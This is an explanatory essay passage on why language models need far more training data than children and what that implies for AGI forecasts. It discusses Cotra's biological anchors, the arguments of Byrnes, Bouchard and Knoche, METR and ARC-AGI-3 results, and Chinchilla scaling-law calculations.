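The 2022 version of the paper gave an earlier date, forecasting that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) explain that they had counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half of them from books, scientific papers and similar collections. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than those collections, which multiplied the estimate by five. They also found that training on the same text more than once does little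 harm, which multiplied it again by two to five.

Only an inefficient learner could run out of text to train on. The indexed web has enough words to give nearly a million people 400 million each, Frank's upper limit for a 20-year-old, without giving any two of them the same text.

Villalobos and colleagues consider synthetic data, which is text that models write themselves, one of the most promising ways around a data shortage. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, enough to exceed GPT-3's entire training text in three days. Evidence of its usefulness was mixed. Models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to produce repetitive, unrealistic text, though mixing in human writing helps. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, learned entirely by playing against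 itself, and programs for mathematics and coding can test their own attempts. Reinforcement learning also benefits from such checks, because a model's checked attempts become its training data.

Even if every image and video were as useful as text, which is doubtful, adding them to the indexed web would only about quadruple the stock of training data, and at the current rate developers would use up the addition in under two years. Closed platforms and private messages would last about another year and a half, but using them would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write would be uneconomical, since 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers could also keep enlarging the network without adding text, but the benefit would eventually level off.

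The remaining reply is that models are becoming more efficient. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly because of better use of data. If that continues, models will need less text to reach the same performance as the supply runs out.

Elon Musk claimed that AI companies had exhausted all human data for training, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined rejects these claims in *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. In *AI in 2030*, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, expect the largest training runs of 2030 to use 1,000 times the computation of the largest in 2025. They think that finding enough data for these runs may be hard, but that synthetic data together with images, sound and video should make it possible.

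### Jobs with few examples

Text is plentiful compared with examples of most kinds of skilled work. Nobody has recorded a million people each running a steel company for a decade, and a model that needs that much experience to learn the job may never get it.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the most careful statement of this worry in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She was trying to predict when developers would be able to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She noted that professional video-game players train for a few years, while AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 400,000. She thought a single model that transformed the economy on its own would probably have to "learn new skills and concepts about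 as efficiently as a human". It would have to pick up unfamiliar jobs as people do if it were to replace workers across the economy, and speeding up research would require it to absorb new ideas faster than human colleagues could explain them.

Cotra's condition concerns how efficiently a model learns a new task, whereas the data gap measures how efficiently it learns from scratch. A model could meet her condition after very inefficient pretraining, and she thought this was the likely route. Researchers had used the standard training procedure for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that they would soon design one that learned as people do. She expected them to rely on meta-learning instead. In 2020 she wasn't convinced that GPT-3 had got far with meta-learning, because the tasks it learned in context were mostly ones a person could do from the description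 alone in under a minute.

She also estimated the cost of a more convincing demonstration: training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed one hour of play per training example, tens of billions of examples, and a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain. Her estimate was about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

Many jobs don't require a system that learns from as little data as a person. Cotra guessed that networks trained by existing methods could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient. This work included customer service, routine coding and repetitive factory work, which consist of short tasks with plenty of examples to learn from.

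Training an AI on far more data than a person needs can make sense because the trained model can be copied. A person's training produces one skilled worker, but a company can run a trained model on as many computers as it has. In a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Cotra imagined a system like GPT-3 "replicated everywhere, used everywhere" and general enough to transform the economy, though not necessarily full AGI. If a professional StarCraft player needs four years of practice, AlphaStar's 400,000 years equal the training of 100,000 professionals. That much practice is reasonable for a skill that a million copies will use, though it would be absurd for a single player.

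This works only if 400,000 years of experience are available. AlphaStar got them because StarCraft runs on a computer and can run faster than real time, but a steel company can't be sped up that way. Many copies of an AI could gain experience in parallel, so 10,000 copies working for a year would collect 10,000 years of it. However, all 10,000 would also make a beginner's mistakes.

Some people still argue that AI's need for data will hold it back. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether a shortage of data could stop AI from automating most work quickly. One of the strongest objections it considers is that developers would need millions of step-by-step records of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought expects data to slow progress but doubts that it would stop progress from accelerating. Transformer's *A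 data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes sceptics who doubt that synthetic data can teach a model a general way of learning, or that money can remove the obstacles within months. By some guesses, AI companies may already use about a fifth of their computing power to generate data, which would cost each of them billions of dollars.

### Counting inefficiency as computation

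Cotra's forecast took account of inefficient learning by converting it into a larger computing bill. She compared the computation needed to train a transformative model with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The smallest is what a human brain does while growing up:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ operations.

GPT-3's training computation follows from a rule of thumb that each token costs six operations per parameter:

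6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

By this measure, GPT-3's training used about a third as much computation as a human lifetime. Cotra estimates that it also took in 100 lifetimes of reading. Each of these lifetimes consists of reading day and night, so it holds far more words than the 400 million a very literate 20-year-old has taken in. Both results can be true because GPT-3 used very little computation on each token.

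| | Human lifetime of non-stop reading | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 billion | 300 billion |
| Operations per token | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | about 10¹² |
| Total operations | 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 therefore used text inefficiently but used computation sparingly. For a forecaster who expects computing power to be the scarce resource, GPT-3's need for so much text isn't a serious handicap until the text runs out.

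Cotra adjusted the lifetime anchor up by a factor of about 1,000, to a likely requirement of 10²⁷ operations. Her first reason was that models already needed far more data than a person gets. She was also sceptical of the anchor as a whole, because it implied that wealthy companies could already have trained a transformative model but hadn't.

She gave more weight to estimates based on the neural networks that people were actually building. These multiply three quantities:

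training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples.

The number of training examples needed grows with the size of the network. The length of each example depends on how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has improved the model. A moment is enough for predicting text. If the aim is a model that learns new skills quickly, it may take months or years, because evolution selected animals over whole generations. Cotra was unsure which applied, and her estimates ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations depending on the answer. Building a good learner could therefore take ten million times more computation than building a good predictor.

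She also listed reasons why short examples might be enough. People could reward a model for behaviour that tends to have good results later, as parents reward children for brushing their teeth, or the model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together.

### Birds and planes

In January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* turned the aeroplane comparison into an argument against the critics. Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic of the late 1800s who argues that powered flight is far off because birds soar for miles without flapping and nobody knows how. The sceptic would have been right that nobody understood soaring, but figures collected by Kokotajlo's research assistant show that powered flight arrived at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. Planes flew even though they used far more energy than birds.

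He thought the common argument that general AI is far off because the brain has some impressive property nobody can build into a machine was worthless as evidence. Evolution would have given the brain such properties whether or not a machine needed them. A brain that needed more data to learn would require a longer childhood, which would give predators more time to kill the animal, so evolution had good reason to produce brains that learn from little data. People would probably learn efficiently even if a cruder network that needed more data could do all the same work.

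To count, he wrote, an argument must show that transformative AI needs the property and that developers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computing power. He then wrote a version about data efficiency that tries to do both:

- Managing corporations, leading armies and designing chips offer little experience to learn from. A slow learner's skills would be out of date by the time it had them, or it would make expensive mistakes along the way.
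- Researchers have tried for decades to make networks learn as efficiently as people. Networks do improve in this respect as they grow, but the trend leaves them behind people even at much larger sizes, and copying evolution's search would take too much computation.

Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up plausible claims for it without checking them, and some looked false to him. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as well that flying machines would need birds' energy efficiency or their control in the air. The efficiency turned out to be unnecessary, and control was easier to achieve than it looked. He admitted that one historical case was weak evidence, and a critic can fairly answer that learning is more central to intelligence than fuel economy is to flight.

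In the discussion under the post, he added a counterargument. An inefficient learner needs more computation, and little more will be available in the short run. So transformative AI that arrives soon probably needs data efficiency, even if transformative AI in general doesn't. Another forecaster in the discussion expected that networks would never match people's data efficiency during training, because evolution has built prior knowledge into people that engineers will find hard to supply. But he thought extra data could make up for it. Using his own version of Cotra's model, and assuming that short training examples would be enough, he got a median date of 2041 for transformative AI, while Kokotajlo got 2031.

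### The record since GPT-3

Training corpora kept growing after GPT-3. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 120 times as many as GPT-3. If a larger data gap between a system and a child put the system further from general AI, the models of 2025 should have been further from it than GPT-3 was.

However, AI models can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which barely changes the trend. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for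 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what Cotra had in mind, because it gives the player unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and in September the foundation measured 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its standard set-up. Solving puzzles is very different from running a company, but the gain is in learning something new on the spot, where the critics had most reason to expect models to struggle.

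Pinker wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

This doesn't show that extra text caused the gains, because developers also used more computing power, improved network designs, and added a great deal of reinforcement learning. Whatever the cause, the critics' inference fails, because capability rose steeply while models still learned from far more text than any person reads.

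Forecasts that allowed for inefficient learning have mostly looked too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's premises held up impressively but that her main forecast, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. She had already moved it to 2040 by 2022. This doesn't show that she overestimated how much computation inefficient learning needs, since the error may lie elsewhere in her calculation. Matching a lifetime's computation also wasn't enough. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 50 times the lifetime anchor, and the economy changed little.

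People still disagree about whether general AI is close. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. It argues that the heads of AI companies are too optimistic but puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in June 2026 that AGI was only a few years away.

Until a system meets a definition like that one, we can't rule out from past results that the remaining progress toward general AI requires close to human efficiency on new tasks. The jobs most likely to require it are those without a simulator, an answer key or a large archive of examples. Critics can reasonably argue that models will be slow to learn those jobs, but the argument depends on how quickly trained models learn new tasks, and the 225 billion words GPT-3 was trained on are poor evidence of that.

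## Does the gap show that a better learning method exists?

A child's brain learns a language from about 100 million words or fewer, so learning from that little speech is physically possible. Some writers take this as a sign that AI developers are using the wrong method and that a far better one remains to be found, but they draw different conclusions. Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who raised the example of blind people, expects somebody to find the method and expects it to run on cheap hardware. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks AGI is far away because nobody knows how to close the gap. Samuel Knoche, who wrote the 2026 LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, thinks most of the gap has ordinary causes and supports neither conclusion.

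The brain proves that a system with its structure, senses and evolutionary history can learn from little data, but this leaves open whether a computer could do so with little computation or through one simple method.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Current models are not AGI. None can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help, and people can.
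2. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm in about 100 million repeating units. It starts out random, so its abilities have to come from learning.
3. The design of the whole brain fits in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same design invented farming, computers and rockets.
4. So there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered, and large language models lack it.
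5. A machine that had it would need about one gaming graphics card to think at human speed, and the same card would be enough to train it from nothing.

Byrnes estimates that training a system with the new method would take a thousandth of the computation that language models were using in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build such a system, and governments could not control its development by watching data centres. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away, and that once the new method gives any impressive results, at most 30 person-years of research would take it past human ability.

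The data gap is not one of these premises. In a comment on Knoche's post, Byrnes wrote that he thinks the brain learns from far less data than existing networks, but that his main reason for expecting cheap AGI is his estimate of how much computation the brain does.

The first four steps are plausible but unproven. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that dozens of theories disagree. An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable method by now. He answers that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, has a million-dollar prize and may still turn out to have an elegant proof. That is a fair answer, but it gives no reason to think the method is simple.

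Step 5 is the most doubtful. Cotra put a human lifetime at 10²⁴ operations. The best gaming cards do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 300 years,

to do as much. Byrnes must therefore think that the brain does much less useful computation than Cotra assumed. A small genome doesn't help him here, because a short program can take a very long time to run.

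### Bouchard's argument

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, starts from a definition. Together with a second post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, the argument is:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly and efficiently. A large stock of skills learned slowly is something else.
2. Current AI systems learn extremely slowly, and making them larger won't fix that.
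3. Data efficiency is one of six unsolved problems in basic research. The others are hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. Language models have made no progress on any of them.
4. AGI is as far away as the time it takes to solve all six, which is hard to predict.
5. So AGI is far away. Bouchard puts the chance of it arriving before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

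The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. If nobody can predict when researchers will solve these problems, nobody can be 99.9% sure that they won't do it within seven years. A commenter under Knoche's post pointed out that a working prototype could appear at any time and reach the scale of the largest models within a year. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check had spread that fast in 2025, becoming a central part of training at every leading company.

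Step 3 also goes too far. GPT-3's use of examples in its prompt was progress in learning new tasks efficiently, and so were the 2026 results on unfamiliar puzzles. Bouchard has a stronger case about the efficiency of learning from scratch, where Patel also doubts that developers have made much progress. Patel thinks they have mostly supplied more and better data.

Knoche first described Byrnes and Bouchard as reaching nearly opposite conclusions, but changed the sentence after Byrnes replied that the two positions sounded very compatible to him. Byrnes and Bouchard both think that something fundamental is missing, and the claim that nobody has the method is consistent with the claim that it would take little compute to run. They disagree about the danger and the dates, since Byrnes's range begins in 2030.

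### Knoche's ordinary causes

Much of Knoche's argument is that people compare a child who has the benefit of evolution and years of experience with a network that starts from nothing. He also says AI companies have had little reason to use less text, because new text was cheaper than the computation needed to learn more from the text they already had. These points leave open what the brain's learning method might contain that GPT-3's lacked.

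One candidate is the rule the brain uses to adjust its connections. Researchers don't know this rule, but it almost certainly differs from the one used to train neural networks, which sends precise error signals backwards through every layer. Knoche doubts that the difference explains much, because the brain-like rules that researchers have proposed don't beat the standard one on large models. This is only modest evidence, since the brain may not use any of the proposed rules.

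Another possible explanation is the brain's inborn drives, such as curiosity, which determine what it finds rewarding. Agent57, a game-playing program with a built-in reward for finding novelty, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including some where players score so rarely that earlier programs had learned almost nothing. Knoche thinks such drives are probably part of the explanation, though developers would need computation to rediscover the more specialised ones.

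He gives most weight to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, then uses those predictions to practise or plan. One real experience can therefore yield many simulated ones. Language models mostly learn by actually attempting tasks, and nobody has built a predictive model of this kind that covers everything they do.

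The evidence comes from games. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 (2024) had a median score of 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1. It beat the benchmark on 15 games but did far worse than people on some of the others, scoring 100 points on *Private Eye* against their roughly 70,000. That game requires long exploration with few rewards, and people already know what doors and clues are when they start.

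Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the rest "in its head", he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A person replaying a memory is also not paying attention to anything else, so in people replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it.

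This objection applies to anyone who counts two hours of play as all of the program's training. It would be much weaker if the brain ran fast simulations unconsciously. Another commenter suggested that it might, and Byrnes found that implausible but gave no argument in the thread. How much practice the brain gets from each experience is an open question in neuroscience.

### Learning to drive after eighteen years

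Byrnes and Knoche came closest to a testable disagreement when they argued about learning to drive. A teenager learns in a few dozen hours, while Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. Both agree that this comparison is unfair because it ignores the teenager's earlier life.

Byrnes therefore imagines giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours of driving with minimal instruction. He says that no existing algorithm would end up driving as well as a person. If one could, somebody would have used it by now, because it would have been far easier than what Tesla and Waymo have done.

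Knoche blames the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters if each takes half a byte. The brain has nearly 5,000 times that many connections, and a small network may need far more examples to drive equally well. He thinks there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive like a person from about two years of varied real driving.

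Two years of driving is still far more than 30 hours, and Knoche accepts that researchers lack some of the ideas needed to train a car the way people learn. So Byrnes seems right that nobody can yet do this, even when the learner gets a childhood's worth of experience. But the missing ideas may not form a single method, and they may not reduce the computation required.

### Whether brain size explains the gap

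Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same error, and the brain is very large. If each of its 150 trillion connections counts as one parameter, it is about 860 times the size of GPT-3. The formula for the learning curve can show how much that is worth once it includes the size of the network:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The added term, A/N^α, shrinks as the number of parameters N grows. D is again the amount of text in tokens. The Chinchilla paper fitted the other constants to more than 400 training runs, and a 2024 replication corrected the fit.

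| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla paper | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| 2024 replication | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The part that depends on size and the part that depends on data are added together, so shrinking one does nothing to the other. A child's 100 million words come to about 130 million tokens. The two fits then give:

| Part of the error | Chinchilla paper | 2024 replication |
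|---|---|---|
| Size: GPT-3's 175 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Size: 150 trillion parameters | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Data: GPT-3's 300 billion tokens | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Data: a child's 130 million tokens | 2.00 | 2.24 |

Enlarging GPT-3 to the size of a brain would reduce its error by only about 0.06. Training it on only as many tokens as a child hears would add about 1.8 by the Chinchilla figures, and no number of parameters could remove that. GPT-3's predicted total error is 1.98, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about one in seven. An infinitely large network trained on as many tokens as a child hears would have an error of 3.70, equivalent to a probability of about one in 40.

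With the Chinchilla constants, the formula also implies that a brain-sized network would need about 135 billion tokens of text to match GPT-3's error. With the replication's constants, it would need about 120 billion. Both amounts are roughly 1,000 times what a child gets.

Patel uses the same reasoning to argue that even unlimited parameters would cut the data a model needs by a factor of only about ten. His starting point is a model whose developers have divided a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way. At that point, the size part of the error is β/α times the data part. Removing the size part lets the data part grow until it fills the space, so the model can manage with less text by a factor of

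(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

That is 8.5 for the Chinchilla constants and 7.1 for the replication's. GPT-3 would save less, a factor of two or three, because it was already larger than ideal for the amount of text it was trained on.

The child's row of the table isn't reliable, because the Chinchilla formula was fit to runs of 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and 130 million is nearly 40 times less than the smallest of these. When Feng and Frank tested the formula on corpora the size of a child's, it failed. The 2.00 and 2.24 are extrapolations, and the real numbers could be quite different. The estimate for a brain-sized network with GPT-3's error is safer because its token count is within the tested range. The network's size is untested, but the part of the error that depends on size is already close to zero and can't fall much further.

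The calculation also keeps the error fixed, which isn't quite the right comparison. Knoche notes that people are worse than language models at guessing the next token, so a child never reaches GPT-3's error. Nobody knows what value of L corresponds to a child's ability to hold a conversation or learn a board game.

Finally, the constants describe transformers trained in the usual way. A different training method could have a different B and β, or follow another formula entirely, and the Chinchilla runs can't rule that out. Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* explores one such possibility, that the brain resembles an enormous network that takes very large learning steps on a small amount of data.

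If the brain learns roughly as GPT-3 did, size therefore does little to explain why GPT-3 needed so much more text than a child. Anyone who still thinks size explains most of the gap also has to assume a different way of training, which concedes much of what Byrnes says.

### Paying for data with computation

Developers can get more out of a fixed amount of text by using more computation. The simplest way is to train on the text several times. According to Knoche, up to four passes lower the error almost as much as a single pass over proportionally more text. ELC-BERT, the BabyLM winner, used hundreds of passes.

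A more elaborate method is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and others introduced in 2025:

1. Search the corpus for pairs of documents about similar things.
2. Train a model to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. Run that model over the whole corpus to produce new documents, and mix them into the training text.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly use the fact that two documents may express the same idea. One alternative searches for related documents and trains an extra model to write new ones that keep the idea but change the angle or style. Researchers tested this method by training networks with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. They compared these with networks trained repeatedly on the original text and networks trained on 20 times as much real text. At best, the synthetic documents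 gave about 60% of the improvement in question answering that the extra real text gave. The method also requires computation for the search, the extra model and the writing.

Saving data doesn't always require more computation. In 2026, Lee and others first trained a network on about 160 million tokens of abstract grid patterns, each produced by a hidden rule that the network had to infer. Ordinary training on text, mathematics or code then went 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The patterns worked better as preparation than ten times as many tokens of web text. So a useful bias can come from data that contains no language, which lends some support to the idea that evolution could have supplied one.

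Knoche expects gains like this, which need no extra computation, to become rarer, after which developers will have to use more computation to improve data efficiency. He concludes that training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best gaming card can supply. His estimate is a guess based on existing methods, but Byrnes argues that the right method doesn't exist yet.

The data savings measured so far are also small compared with the gap. GPT-3's training text is 2,250 times the BabyLM budget. If four passes over the text cut the data needed by a factor of 4, unlimited model size cut it by a factor of 8.5, and the two could simply be multiplied, they would account for a factor of 34 and leave a factor of 66. For basic grammar, BabyLM has already closed most of the gap. For everyday knowledge, the remainder would have to come from the senses, inborn biases or a better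 method, and Knoche's post doesn't measure how much each supplies. The post is more convincing that ordinary causes could explain the gap than that they do.

### Who is looking for a better method

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise much worse than people. He took people's ability as proof that better generalisation is possible, but added that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. How much computation neurons do is also the main uncertainty in the dispute between Byrnes and Knoche. Sutskever said he had ideas about the solution but declined to describe them.

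Some new companies, such as Flapping Airplanes, which launched in January 2026, mainly aim to train models on much less data. Flapping Airplanes' investors evidently think a better method is likely enough to be worth funding, but their investment is little evidence of how soon anyone will find one.

The views make different predictions:

| | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
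| Byrnes | A new kind of learner that needs far less data and far less computation; language models never build a large company unaided | A language model that does build one, or data savings that always cost more computation |
| Bouchard | Larger models stay slow learners, and there is no AGI before 2033 | A scaled-up version of current models that learns unfamiliar jobs as quickly as people do |
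| Knoche | The gap narrows piece by piece, mostly at the price of more computation | A cheap system that learns language and everyday knowledge from a child's experience |

Current evidence doesn't separate the competing views well. The 2024 link between computation and BabyLM scores fits Knoche's view, but it mostly disappeared from the text tracks a year later. Grammar tests after training on 100 million words are also too easy, since several existing methods already do well on them. A better experiment would give each system the same mixture of text, video and practice, teach it something new, and record how many examples and how much computation it needed. Byrnes's example of an imaginary 18-year-old driver describes a test of this kind, and nobody has yet built a machine that could pass it.
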